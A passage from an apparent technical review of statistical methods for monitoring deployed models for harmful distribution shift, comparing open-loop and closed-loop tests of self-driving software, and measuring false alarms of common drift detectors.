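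Monitoring has no planned end, so the manufacturer would have to divide the 5% among an unlimited number of tests. It could give half to the first test, a quarter to the second and so on, but the tenth would get only 0.005%. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) tried both this division and one whose shares shrink more slowly. In their simulations, both were more conservative than a method designed for continuous monitoring.

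When each daily test uses all the data collected so far, the tests share most of their data. The chance of at least one false alarm in a month is therefore below 79%, but it still grows with each test. Podkopaev and Ramdas recalculated an ordinary 90% bound after each new observation. The share of runs with at least one false alarm soon exceeded 10%, although the bound was accurate for any single sample size chosen in advance.

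### Tracking a bound that holds at every time

Podkopaev and Ramdas instead calculate a bound that the manufacturer can check after every label. They compare the risk at release, R₀, with the *running risk*, the average of the expected losses since deployment. If R₁, R₂ and so on are the risks for successive cases, the running risk after t cases is

R̄ₜ = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₜ) / t.

For the detector, the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, so the risk is the error rate. The manufacturer chooses a tolerance ε, the largest increase it is willing to ignore, and tests two hypotheses:

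- H₀: R̄ₜ ≤ R₀ + ε at every time t.
- H₁: R̄ₜ > R₀ + ε at some time t.

The procedure has three steps:

1. From labelled test data, calculate an upper bound U on the release risk. The chance that R₀ is above U must be at most δ₁.
2. After each new label, calculate a lower bound Lₜ on the running risk. The chance that R̄ₜ *ever* falls below Lₜ must be at most δ₂.
3. Raise an alarm as soon as Lₜ > U + ε.

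If H₀ is true, the alarm can occur only if one of the bounds is wrong. The chance of a false alarm over the product's whole life is therefore at most δ₁ + δ₂, no matter how often anyone checks the results. For example, 200 errors in 10,000 test pictures give an upper bound of about 2.3% with δ₁ = 2.5%. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the alarm occurs when the lower bound on the running risk exceeds about 3.3%.

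One way to build a bound that holds at every time is to imagine a bettor who starts with one unit of money and bets against the claim that the error rate is at most 2%. After t labelled pictures, the bettor's wealth is

Mₜ = (1 + λ(z₁ − 0.02)) × … × (1 + λ(zₜ − 0.02)),

where z is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, and λ is the size of the bet. With λ = 1.02, each error doubles the wealth and each correct answer reduces it by about 2%. If the claim is true, the bets do not make money on average, and a theorem known as Ville's inequality limits the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 to one in 20. If the error rate is 4% from the start, the wealth reaches 20 after roughly 400 pictures on average, about as many as the single test needed.

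To get a lower bound on the error rate after release, engineers run this game against every possible rate and take the lowest one against which the wealth has not yet reached the limit. This bound assumes that the error rate is constant. When the rate may drift, Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different bound that remains valid for the running average of the error rate.

They tested the method on a network trained on clean images of handwritten digits. The network received either clean or distorted images in batches of 50, and the test checked for a 10% rise in misclassification. The distortions included blurring the digits, drawing a zigzag over them and shifting their position. Only the shift in position was consistently harmful, although it is arguably the least harmful to a human. In a second experiment, they added three levels of fog to photographs. The model output a set of possible answers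 that was supposed to contain the correct one 90% of the time. With a tolerance of five percentage points, only the heaviest fog caused a significant loss of performance.

The guarantee allows any kind of shift, but it requires a loss with known bounds, independent cases, and labels that represent the cases in use. It limits only false alarms, so a detector can perform worse than the tolerance allows for a long time before the lower bound shows it.

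### When the rise comes late

The running risk responds slowly to a late change because it averages over the whole period since deployment. If the detector has an error rate of 2% for 300 days and then 4%, the running risk takes another 300 days to reach 3%. With a tolerance of one point, H₀ remains true throughout those 300 days, so even a perfect test of these hypotheses should not raise an alarm.

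*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses the betting game directly to test whether the *present* risk has exceeded a limit. The hypothesis no longer involves an average, but a late change is still harder to detect because the bettor has been losing money. In the example above, 100 days at 2% with 20 labels a day would typically reduce the bettor's wealth to about three millionths of a unit. If the risk then rose to 4%, the wealth would take about another 100 days to reach 20.

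One remedy is to use only recent cases. Timans and colleagues find that this sliding window shortens the delay but makes the test more sensitive to the few cases in the window, so false alarms become more likely. They tested their method on satellite images, training a classifier on the first 11 years of a 16-year collection and monitoring it on the last five. Among the methods with a false-alarm guarantee, theirs had the shortest delays. Comparing the observed running average directly with the limit sometimes raised an alarm too early.

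Another remedy is to top the wealth back up to one unit whenever it falls below that. The manufacturer can then no longer promise that a false alarm will probably never happen, only that the average time from deployment to the first one will be at least some minimum. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a related conversion, which starts a new test at every time step and guarantees an average of at least 1/δ steps before a false alarm. With δ = 5%, the guaranteed average is only 20 labels, or one day.

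The manufacturer can guarantee an average of at least a year, or 7,300 labels, before a false alarm by raising the wealth limit from 20 to 7,300. By a bound that Cao gives for this kind of test, detecting a rise from 2% to 4% then takes at most about 1,200 labels on average, or 60 days instead of 20, whenever the rise begins. The chance of a false alarm in the first 30 days is at most about 8%, compared with 79% for the uncorrected daily tests.

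### Replacing labels with predicted errors

For cases where labels are unavailable, *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a second model to predict the errors of the first. This may be easier than predicting the correct answer, since the second model only has to recognise the groups of inputs on which the first model performs badly.

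Amoukou and colleagues use the predicted errors only to separate cases with large errors from the rest, because the predictions are often too inaccurate to replace the true errors in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. They flag a case when its predicted error is above a threshold, which they choose on labelled data to catch as many large errors as possible while keeping false flags to at most 20% of all flags. After deployment, they track the share of cases that are flagged.

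For example, suppose 10% of cases at release had large errors, and the error predictor correctly flagged 7.5% of all cases and falsely flagged another 1.5%. If it flags 15% of cases in use, and false flags still make up at most 1.5% of all cases, then at least 13.5% of cases now have large errors. The full test also subtracts a margin for sampling error, and raises an alarm when the result exceeds the tolerance plus an upper bound on the rate of large errors at release. A more sensitive version compares the 13.5% with the 7.5% that the predictor correctly flagged at release.

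The guarantee assumes that false flags, averaged over time, are no more common in use than at release. If fog makes the error predictor flag many pictures that the detector handles correctly, the test can raise a false alarm. The assumption held in only about half of the cases that Amoukou and colleagues examined, though when it failed, the rate of false flags was often less than one percentage point above the rate at release. Checking the assumption in a real deployment would require the missing labels.

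Even when the assumption holds, the test can miss a rise in errors. Suppose the error predictor flags none of the blurred shapes in the example. False flags are then equally common in both worlds and the false-alarm guarantee still holds, but the test cannot detect the additional missed pedestrians.

Amoukou and colleagues generated more than 7,000 shifts in four tabular datasets by withholding part of the data from training and reintroducing it later. They counted a shift as harmful if the same test raised an alarm when given the true errors. Their more sensitive version detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. When the test used the predicted errors directly, it detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. The error predictors were weak, explaining 10% to 26% of the variation in the true errors.

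The test performed less well on natural shifts. An income model was trained on 2014 census data for each US state and Puerto Rico, then applied to the other places and to later years. The test detected 48% of harmful shifts, on average about 430 cases after the shift began, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. An alarm was therefore good evidence of harm, but the test missed about half of the harmful shifts, so the absence of an alarm was weak evidence of safety.

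### Correcting predicted labels with a few true ones

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many predicted ones. A second model guesses the correct answers for the unlabelled cases, and the labelled cases reveal how far its guesses distort the estimate:

estimated risk = η × (error rate by guessed labels, unlabelled cases) + (error rate by true labels, labelled cases) − η × (error rate by guessed labels, labelled cases).

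The number η determines how much weight the guesses get. Suppose the detector is wrong on 6% of 1,500 unlabelled pictures and 7% of 100 labelled ones when judged by guessed labels, and on 4% of the labelled ones when judged by true labels. With η = 1, the estimate is 6% + 4% − 7% = 3%. This is lower than the 4% from the true labels alone because, judged by the guesses, the labelled sample seems slightly harder than average.

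On average the errors in the guesses cancel out, because they affect the labelled and unlabelled cases equally. The monitor then applies the alarm rule of Podkopaev and Ramdas to the corrected estimates. The limit on false alarms holds however bad the guesses are, but every time step needs at least one true label. The labelled and unlabelled cases must also come from the same distribution, so if staff label only the clearest pictures, the correction will be wrong. Finally, engineers must set η from past data only.

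In the experiments, each step supplied one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases, and the total allowance for false alarms was a generous 25%. One test added increasing noise to photographs, and the classifier's risk exceeded the limit at step 600. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 760 and the labels-only monitor at about step 800. A monitor without labels raised no alarm during the experiment. In another test, a language model began to receive harder questions, and its risk exceeded the limit at step 280. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 500 and the labels-only monitor at about step 530. Using predicted labels shortened the delay by about 20% in the first test and 12% in the second.

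Better guesses led to earlier alarms. With an adaptive η, the average alarm on the language task came at step 509 when a small model supplied the guesses and at step 450 when GPT-4.1 supplied them.

Bad guesses can make the monitor slower than one that ignores them. Each corrected estimate can range from −η to 1 + η instead of 0 to 1, and this wider range requires a larger safety margin. Zhang and colleagues' approximate formula for the delay shows that the guesses must reduce the variance enough to offset this. For a detector with a 4% error rate and an alarm limit of 2%, the formula gives a delay of about 770 steps using labels alone (with δ₂ = 5%, η = 1 and the best setting of the bound for each monitor). Perfect guesses would reduce the delay to about 520 steps, but guesses that have a correlation of 0.5 with the true errors would increase it to about 1,170. A second detector with the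 same blind spots would therefore be of little use for making the guesses, though the true labels would still eventually reveal the problem.

### Choosing when to buy labels

Inputs can also help by showing when labels are worth buying. If the manufacturer labels every hundredth picture, a change that begins just after one label goes unobserved for the next 99 pictures. Cao proves that this waiting cannot be avoided by any rule that decides what to label from past labels alone. When the label budget is small, the worst-case average delay is at least approximately

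(log A) / h + 1/b

inputs. Here b is the share of inputs that the monitor labels while the model is safe, and A sets the strictness of the false-alarm limit. The number h measures how much evidence one label provides, and is larger when the error rate has risen further. The first term applies even if the monitor labels everything, and the second is the wait for the next label. If the monitor labels one input in 1,000, the wait adds about 1,000 inputs.

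Cao's alternative monitor checks the average of the inputs in successive blocks. If one block looks unusual, the monitor requests every label in the next block. Only labels can trigger an alarm, so a harmless shift in the inputs does not weaken the false-alarm guarantee. Cao tested this on two census tasks, predicting income and travel time, with normal labelling budgets of 1%, 0.5% and 0.2%. When a harmful change also shifted the inputs, the best of three rules based on past labels took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long as Cao's monitor to detect it, with the largest differences at the smallest budget.

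This monitor can request many labels after a harmless shift, because the budget applies only while the inputs look as they did at release. After the change from California to DC, it requested more than 99.7% of all labels. It also does badly when errors rise while the inputs stay the same. On the travel-time task with the 0.2% budget, it failed to detect such a rise within 200,000 cases in all 500 runs, whereas a rule based on past labels failed in only two runs. A hybrid that divided the budget between the two methods failed in 49 runs, and it was almost as fast as the input-triggered monitor when the inputs did shift.

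## Experiments comparing component tests with system tests

The monitoring methods described so far mostly count a component's errors. This count helps detect danger only if the system is less safe when the component makes more errors. Researchers can check this by testing the same model both on recorded inputs and in control of a simulated vehicle.

### Three steering networks tested both ways

*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) compares component tests with system tests for three neural networks that steer a car. The networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, came from a public competition. Each takes images from a forward-facing camera and outputs a steering angle. The angle goes straight to the car, so no tracker or other software can correct an error or make it worse.

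The simulated scenarios had 32 adjustable properties, such as the shape of the road, the weather and the car's speed. Ul Haq and colleagues generated 90 scenarios, enough for every pair of values to occur together at least once. In the open-loop test, the simulator calculated the correct steering angle for each picture from the shape of the road, and the score was the network's average error. In the closed-loop test, the network steered the car through the same scenario, and the score was the car's greatest distance from the centre of the lane.

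They counted a run as safe if this distance stayed below about one metre, and an average steering error as acceptable if it was below 2.5°. They calculated that a 2.5° error would carry a car one metre sideways in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h.

| Network | Acceptable error, safe run | Acceptable error, unsafe run | Large error, unsafe run | Large error, safe run | Tests disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
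| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 36 | 1 | 45.5% |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 15 | 0 | 63.3% |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 23 | 1 | 60.0% |
| All | 44 | 150 | 74 | 2 | 56.3% |

Of the 224 unsafe runs, 150 had an acceptable steering error. Passing the component test was weak evidence of safety, since the car strayed too far in 77% of the runs that passed, compared with 83% of all runs. A large steering error was stronger evidence of danger, as 74 of the 76 runs that had one were unsafe. In the other two, the car stayed within the limit only because the road was short.

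These percentages partly reflect how badly the networks drove. The competition's test video showed only sunny weather, but the scenarios included rain, snow and fog. If a car rarely failed, most of its runs would be safe, including most of those with a small steering error.

The threshold for steering error may also have been too lenient. A car that travels in a straight line 2.5° off course drifts one metre in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h, but a car whose wheels are turned 2.5° too far keeps turning and can drift further. Ul Haq and colleagues report that halving the threshold changes the counts but not the conclusion. They also calculated a rank correlation, which does not depend on a threshold and is 1 if the two tests put the scenarios in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. It was below 0.5 for all three networks. Codevilla and colleagues had already found a similarly weak correlation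 in 2018, using networks trained on simulated pictures.

### How small errors add up

In one scenario, the steering error was below 1° in every picture, but in the closed-loop test the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane. Ul Haq and colleagues explain that small errors accumulate in such cases. A car travelling at 30 km/h and pointing 1° to the left of its lane drifts about 15 centimetres a second, so it is about 1.5 metres off centre after ten seconds.

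The average error does not show this drift because it leaves out the direction of each error. A network whose error alternates between 1° left and 1° right has the same average error as one whose error is always 1° left, but only the second steadily drifts out of its lane. Similarly, the detector's miss rate does not distinguish five scattered misses from five in a row.

The open-loop test also leaves out what the camera would see after the network's errors had moved the car off course. A network that has seen few pictures from the edge of a lane may steer worse there, taking the car even further from the centre. Codevilla and colleagues found that adding pictures from cameras turned 30 degrees to the left and right made the open-loop test a better predictor of driving performance.

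### Looking for scenarios where the tests agree

A closed-loop run took up to 20 or 30 minutes, so engineers would save a lot of time if they knew when the open-loop test was good enough. To find out, Ul Haq and colleagues first identified the properties of a scenario that best predicted whether the two tests would agree. They then derived simple rules from those properties and simulated more scenarios for each rule until they knew its accuracy to within about ten percentage points. The study took more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation.

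No rule predicted agreement with more than 71% accuracy. The best rule applied to Chauffeur on straight roads with paved surroundings. It had appeared 90% accurate before the third step, but it had been tested on few scenarios by then.

The rules also differed between networks. On curved roads, the tests disagreed in 95% of Autumn's scenarios but only 45% of Chauffeur's, because Chauffeur steered badly enough to fail both tests. A rule for when to skip the simulator may therefore stop working when engineers replace the network.

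### Open-loop scores that include safety

Average error is a crude measure, and newer open-loop tests use better ones. These tests usually evaluate a planner, the part of a self-driving car that chooses its path for the next few seconds. The traditional score is displacement error, the distance between the planned path and the path a human driver took. A planner can score badly by choosing a different but equally safe path, or score well with a path that clips a parked car.

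The NAVSIM benchmark instead simulates what would happen if the car followed the planned path for four seconds while other road users moved as they did in the recording. In its first version, the combined score is

no collision × stays on the road × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) / 12.

Each item is a score between 0 and 1, so a collision that is the car's fault can reduce the whole result to zero.

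*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published open-loop results with results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short simulated routes. Bench2Drive's driving score is the share of the route that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian or 0.6 for hitting a vehicle.

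| Open-loop measure | Rank correlation with driving score | Planners compared |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement error | −0.36 | 7 |
| No collision | 0.45 | 8 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 | 8 |
| Stays on the road | 0.71 | 8 |
| Progress | 0.83 | 8 |
| Combined NAVSIM score | 0.90 | 8 |

For displacement error, the ideal correlation would be −1, because smaller errors are better. The observed correlation of −0.36 is not statistically significant, but seven planners are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The planner with the smallest displacement error had the second-lowest driving score.

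The correlation of 0.90 is significant but imprecise because it is based on only eight planners. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.55 to 0.98. The planners also differed in their sensors, size and training data, and a single planner's driving score can vary by about five points between runs.

The driving score rewards completing the route as well as driving safely, which may be one reason progress was the best single predictor and collision avoidance the worst. Another is that the planners' collision scores were all between 97.8% and 99.5%, which left little variation to correlate with the driving score. A manufacturer therefore can't conclude from the 0.90 correlation that a planner with a higher NAVSIM score will hit fewer people.

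The planner SafeDrive had the best scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, but ranked fifth of the eight planners in the closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this ranking to penalties for driving too slowly. But they also say that the version of Bench2Drive used for these planners reports speed separately and has a longer time limit, so the cause remains unclear.

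Two differences between the benchmarks could weaken the correlation. The first is duration. A planner that drives slightly too slowly loses little in four seconds, but on a whole route it may miss a green light and have to wait. The second is that recorded traffic does not react. If the planner cuts in front of another car, that car continues as it did in the recording, whereas a real driver might brake or swerve.

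### Adding off-course views to recordings

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, propose a test between the open and closed loop. It has three steps:

1. The planner receives a real recorded view and plans a path for the next four seconds. A simple simulation scores this path and calculates where the car would end up.
2. The planner then receives artificial views of the same street and plans another four seconds from each. Engineers have rendered these views in advance from positions around the human driver's, up to two metres to either side.
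3. The test averages the scores of the second plans, giving most weight to the views closest to where the first plan would have taken the car. It multiplies this average by the score of the first plan.

The second step tests whether a planner can recover after drifting off course, which ordinary recordings do not show. The views already exist, so a computer can test them all at once instead of simulating each moment from the one before.

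Cao and colleagues compared their test's scores with closed-loop scores for 83 planners in the nuPlan simulator. Their test explained about 80% of the variation in the closed-loop scores, the best open-loop test explained 70%, and displacement error explained almost none. Most of the improvement over displacement error therefore came from scoring safety and progress, and the off-course views added about ten percentage points. The test ran each planner 13 times per scenario on average, compared with 80 times in the closed loop. Rendering a scene took one to two hours, but engineers can reuse the views for every planner.

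In this comparison, however, the planners received the true positions of other road users instead of camera pictures, so the 80% figure does not show how well the method works for a planner that depends on the artificial pictures.

### Harmless and harmful perception errors

The steering networks controlled the car directly. But in the braking car, a tracker and other software process the detector's output before the car responds, and they can reduce the effect of an error or make it worse.

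In *MoDitector*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured how often random errors in one part of the driving software cause a simulated drive to fail. They added errors to one part at a time in 100 drives that had no failures without them. When they shifted or resized detected objects by up to 10%, about 3% of the drives failed. With changes of up to 50%, 19% failed. When they moved the predicted paths of other road users by up to one metre, 45% failed.

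In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) looked for small perception errors that cause a crash. They tested two planners in five simulated scenarios, such as overtaking a parked vehicle and turning across oncoming traffic. They gave the tracker the true positions of other vehicles with errors added, instead of running a detector.

The search begins by hiding a vehicle from the car completely. If the car then crashes, the search shortens the time the vehicle is hidden until the crash only just happens. It then makes random changes that restore missing detections with slight errors in position and direction. It keeps a change if the perception score rises and the car still crashes.

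In the left-turn scenario, the search found a crash with one missed detection out of 390 and position errors averaging six centimetres. Most of the error sequences it found scored higher than 99% of a leading detector's results on real recordings. The errors occurred mainly when the other vehicle was close, and some misled the tracker by shifting that vehicle's apparent position step by step.

Sadeghi and colleagues had already tuned the system until 100 random samples of the detector's typical errors caused no collision in any scenario. By the zero-failure bound, 100 samples without a collision rule out only failure rates above about 3% in a given scenario, so rarer failures could easily remain.

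The search showed that a car can crash despite a high perception score, but not how often this happens. Small random changes to a harmful sequence often prevented the crash, which suggests that these sequences are isolated cases. Sadeghi and colleagues could not determine whether the total probability of such sequences was low enough for safe driving.

### Weighting errors by their consequences

A component test would predict harm better if it gave more weight to the errors that matter, which *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023) defines as those that change how the planner compares its options.

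In their example, a car two metres wide drives towards a traffic cone that is two to three metres to the left of its centre line. The perception software places the cone zero to one metre to the left, directly in the car's path. The planner assigns a cost of 10 to hitting the cone, 5 to braking hard and 0 to continuing without a collision, so the car brakes even though it would have missed the cone. If the software had placed the cone one to two metres to the left, the position would still have been wrong by a metre, but the car would have continued.

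Li and Yang mathematically split each error into a part that affects the comparison between two actions and a part that does not. In the example, the first part accounts for a third of the error. They also argue against judging an error by how much it changes the car's path. Detecting a nonexistent cone may cause a long but harmless detour, while detecting a cone in slightly the wrong place may cause a small swerve that ends in a collision.

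This method requires access to the planner's costs. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, use only physics. If an object is at distance R, the car closes on it at speed v, and the system takes t seconds to react, the braking needed to avoid a collision is

a = v² / (2(R − vt)),

provided that the object's speed is constant. With their reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a car travelling at 50 km/h towards a standing pedestrian needs the following:

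| Distance when the car detects the pedestrian | Braking needed | Severity under Kaul and colleagues' thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 80 metres | 1.3 m/s² | Safe |
| 40 metres | 2.7 m/s² | Moderate |
| 20 metres | 6.1 m/s² | Imminent |

An ordinary miss rate counts all misses equally, regardless of distance. Kaul and colleagues score a missed object by the hardest braking it would have required during the miss. They score a phantom object by the average braking it would cause multiplied by how long it lasts, which gives the total speed lost. One phantom required only gentle braking but lasted 19 seconds, so the total speed lost was 26 km/h.

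The paper applies these measures to three perception systems on two collections of recorded drives. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below its thresholds for serious consequences. On the first collection, the CenterPoint system reported more phantom cars than the AB3DMOT system (40,172 compared with 36,239), but AB3DMOT's phantoms would have caused about 50% more total speed loss from ghost braking. On the second collection, AB3DMOT did better on both measures.

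The weights also contain errors, because the method checks whether two vehicles could physically collide but ignores lanes, so it includes vehicles on the other side of the road. In the first collection, about 90% of the missed cars that it rated as critical were outside the car's path. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend the method for choosing which errors to examine, but not for certifying safety.

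### Tracing system failures back to components

After a simulated crash, engineers need to know which part of the software to repair. In the MoDitector study, Wang and colleagues first examined the 363 crashes found by two existing search tools and could attribute only 126 to a single part. In the others, errors had typically occurred in several parts before the crash.

MoDitector searches for crashes caused by a part the engineer chooses, which can be perception, prediction, planning or control. It varies the weather and the movements of other vehicles, and favours scenarios that bring the car closer to a collision while the chosen part makes larger errors than the others. It counts a crash only if the chosen part, and no other, exceeded its error limit in the final half second.

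To apply this rule, the tool must not attribute one part's mistakes to another. It therefore evaluates the planner by whether the planned path collides with other vehicles at their predicted positions, even if the earlier parts predicted those positions wrongly. It evaluates the control software by how closely the car follows the planned path, whether or not that path was good.

With the same computing time, MoDitector found an average of 216.7 crashes attributable to the chosen part, compared with 79.0 for the best existing tool. Of the 216.7, prediction accounted for 75.3, planning for 71.7, perception for 55.3 and control for 14.3.

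Wang and colleagues checked the tool's attributions by replacing the blamed part's output with a correct one and running the scenario again. This prevented 89% of the crashes blamed on perception, 89% of those blamed on prediction, and all of those blamed on planning or control. For planning and control, however, the "correct" output was to brake immediately. Braking would prevent many crashes whatever their cause, so the 100% is weak evidence that the tool had blamed the right part.

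The rule also excludes crashes in which several parts fail together, although most crashes in the earlier searches were of this kind. A manufacturer that repaired only the faults MoDitector can attribute to a single part would leave those combinations untested.

### From simulation to physical tests

All the system tests in these experiments ran in simulators, so their value depends on how well simulated driving matches real driving. Ul Haq and colleagues tested one part of this match by checking whether their networks made similar errors on simulated and real images. They generated 100 scenarios that resembled the competition's real test video, and for 92 of them they found a stretch of the video with similar steering angles. They called the results consistent if the network's average error differed by no more than 2.5° between the simulated and real images.

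By this standard, the results were consistent in about 96% of pairs for Autumn, 97% for Komanda and 66% for Chauffeur. In all of Chauffeur's inconsistent pairs, the error was larger on the simulated pictures. Ul Haq and colleagues conclude that simulated pictures can be used in place of real ones.

The tolerance was generous, however, given that the networks' average errors on the whole real video were only between 0.9° and 1.4°. Switching from real to simulated pictures changed the error by an average of about 0.7° for Autumn, 0.6° for Komanda and 2° for Chauffeur. Chauffeur's change was larger than its average error on the real video.

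Cao and colleagues tested how artificial pictures affect a driving model trained only on real ones. The model also outputs a map of its surroundings, which they scored separately from its driving.

| Pictures | Score for the map | Score for the planned path |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Artificial, same positions | 37.6 | 61.0 |
| Artificial, off-course positions | 36.9 | 44.2 |

Artificial pictures made the map much worse but hardly affected the planned path. Moving the car off course made the planned path much worse but hardly affected the map. Testing only the map would therefore have flagged the harmless change and missed the harmful one.

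Both experiments concern pictures, but a simulator must also reproduce brakes, tyres and the behaviour of other drivers. Ul Haq and colleagues cite a 2017 study of robots by Sotiropoulos and colleagues, which found that simulation reproduced most of the faults from outdoor tests and revealed several that outdoor tests could not have found. Finding the same faults is easier than predicting how often they occur. Cao and colleagues state that they have not shown a correlation between results on their test and the performance of real vehicles.

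### What component tests are still good for

A component test can reject a bad model and save the effort of a system test. In Ul Haq and colleagues' experiment, skipping the simulator whenever the steering error was large would have avoided 76 of 270 closed-loop runs. Only two of those 76 would have been wrong rejections, both on short roads. Engineers would still have had to simulate the other 194, because a small error was weak evidence of safety.

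Component tests may also be useful for comparing versions of the same kind of model. Wang and colleagues' comparison of driving benchmarks cites work at Waymo on models of a single design, in which open-loop error and the closed-loop failure rate fell together in a regular way as training data and computing power increased. This relationship did not hold between different designs. An open-loop improvement is therefore better evidence of fewer closed-loop failures when it follows retraining than when it follows a change of design, although it still does not establish the new failure rate.

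Ul Haq and colleagues expect component and system tests to give similar results when a model's outputs do not affect its next inputs, as with a network that only warns the driver. Errors can still occur several in a row, so the test should use continuous recordings and include the software that decides when to warn.

The braking car falls between a warning system and a steering network. The detector has no effect on the car's movement until the car brakes. Engineers can therefore replay recorded approaches through the detector, tracker and radar to find out whether and when the car would first have braked, as long as the human driver in the recording had not already reacted. They need a closed-loop test to find out what happens next, including whether the car stops in time and whether the detector still finds the pedestrian when hard braking tilts the camera towards the road.

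## Experiments on warning signals measured across many inputs

The driving experiments showed that a component's errors only roughly predict system failures. After release, even those errors are hard to count because few inputs have labels. Much monitoring software therefore uses signals that don't require labels, such as whether recent inputs resemble the reference data, how often versions of the model disagree, and how confident the model is. Several experiments have tested how often these signals cause false alarms and how well they predict a loss of accuracy.

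### How common drift detectors work

Suppose the manufacturer of the braking car records the brightness of every picture and compares a recent batch with the release data.

The *population stability index* (PSI), which is popular in credit scoring, divides brightness into bins, usually ten that each hold 10% of the reference pictures. If q is the share of reference pictures in a bin and p is the share of recent ones, then

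PSI = sum over all bins of (p − q) × ln(p / q).

The index is zero if the shares are identical, and a common rule is to raise an alarm above 0.2. If the darkest bin grows from 10% to 20% and the others shrink equally, the index is 0.08. It reaches 0.2 when the darkest bin holds about 27% of the pictures.

The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* (KS) needs no bins. At every brightness level, it compares the shares of old and new pictures darker than that level, and it takes the largest gap. With a large reference set and n recent pictures, chance produces a gap above about 1.36/√n only 5% of the time. For 200 pictures this limit is 9.6 percentage points, so growth of the darkest bin from 10% to 20% is barely detectable. For 10,000 pictures the limit is 1.4 points. Unlike PSI, which measures how large a change is, the KS test measures how unlikely it is to be chance, so with enough data it detects changes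 too small to matter.

Both methods examine one feature at a time, so they miss a change in how features combine. For example, darkness and crowded streets may each be as common as before but now occur together more often. *Kernel distances* compare whole inputs. A kernel is a formula that gives two inputs a similarity score, near 1 if they are almost identical and near 0 if they are very different. The best-known kernel distance, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

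MMD² = average similarity among old inputs + average similarity among new inputs − 2 × average similarity between old and new.

If nothing has changed, new inputs resemble old ones as much as they resemble each other, and the distance between the two sets is close to zero. To find out how large this distance can be by chance, the software combines the two sets, splits the combined set at random many times and recalculates the distance each time. A related method, the least-squares density difference (LSDD), estimates the squared difference between the distributions of the old and new inputs.

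Engineers can also train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, a method known as adversarial validation. They measure its success by the AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random new input higher than a random old one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and one well above that means the inputs have changed.

The software's default settings also affect when an alarm occurs. *Open-Source Drift Detection Tools in Action* (Müller, Abdelaal and Stjelja, 2024) compares three widely used tools. Evidently AI reports a change in a variable if a test's p-value is below 0.05 or a distance is above 0.1, but by default it raises an overall alarm only if more than half of the variables have changed. A change in just one of 14 variables could therefore never raise the overall alarm, however large. NannyML divides recent data into chunks and by default raises an alarm when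 a chunk is more than three standard deviations from the reference average. Alibi-Detect gives a yes-or-no answer at the 5% level. Müller and colleagues warn that a test with the same name can give different results in different tools.

### False alarms when nothing has changed

In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) measured false alarms on a census dataset with 14 features and about 30,000 people. In each simulated 30-day run, every day's batch was a random sample from the reference data, so every alarm was false. In separate runs, Singh gradually raised people's ages over ten days and measured the share of those days with an alarm. The table gives averages over five runs.

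| Detector | False-alarm days in 30, at 50 samples a day | At 100 | At 200 | Days detected, ages raised by 5 years | By 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI, threshold 0.2 | 30 | 29 | 1.6 | 40% | 84% |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 8% | 74% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Classifier, AUC of at least 0.6 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0% | 46% |

The false alarms from PSI are mostly a matter of sample size. Even if nothing has changed, a small batch never falls into the bins in exactly the reference proportions, and every mismatch raises the index. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) gives the size of this effect. With B bins, n recent samples and m reference samples, PSI divided by (1/n + 1/m) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom. The average of that distribution is B −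 1. With ten bins and a large reference set, the expected index when nothing has changed is therefore about

9/n.

This is 0.18 at 50 samples, just below the alarm threshold of 0.2, and 0.045 at 200 samples. At 50 samples, each feature has about a 35% chance of exceeding the threshold. If any of 14 independent features can raise the alarm, it will go off on 99.8% of days, which is consistent with Singh's result.

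The formula fits less well for larger batches. At 100 samples it predicts about seven false-alarm days in 30, but Singh counted 29, and at 200 it predicts almost none. The approximation assumes that every bin holds a reasonable number of samples, but the census data include categorical features with rare categories. When a rare category is missing from a batch, the logarithm adds a large term to the index, which may explain the additional alarms.

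A threshold that depends on the sample size would avoid much of the problem. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) recounts earlier criticism of the fixed rule on these grounds. The chi-square formula gives a threshold of 16.9/n for a 5% false alarm rate on one feature with ten bins, which is 0.34 at 50 samples, 0.085 at 200 and 0.0017 at 10,000. A manufacturer with 10,000 pictures a day might still prefer 0.2, because that threshold would not raise alarms for the tiny changes that a statistical test would detect.

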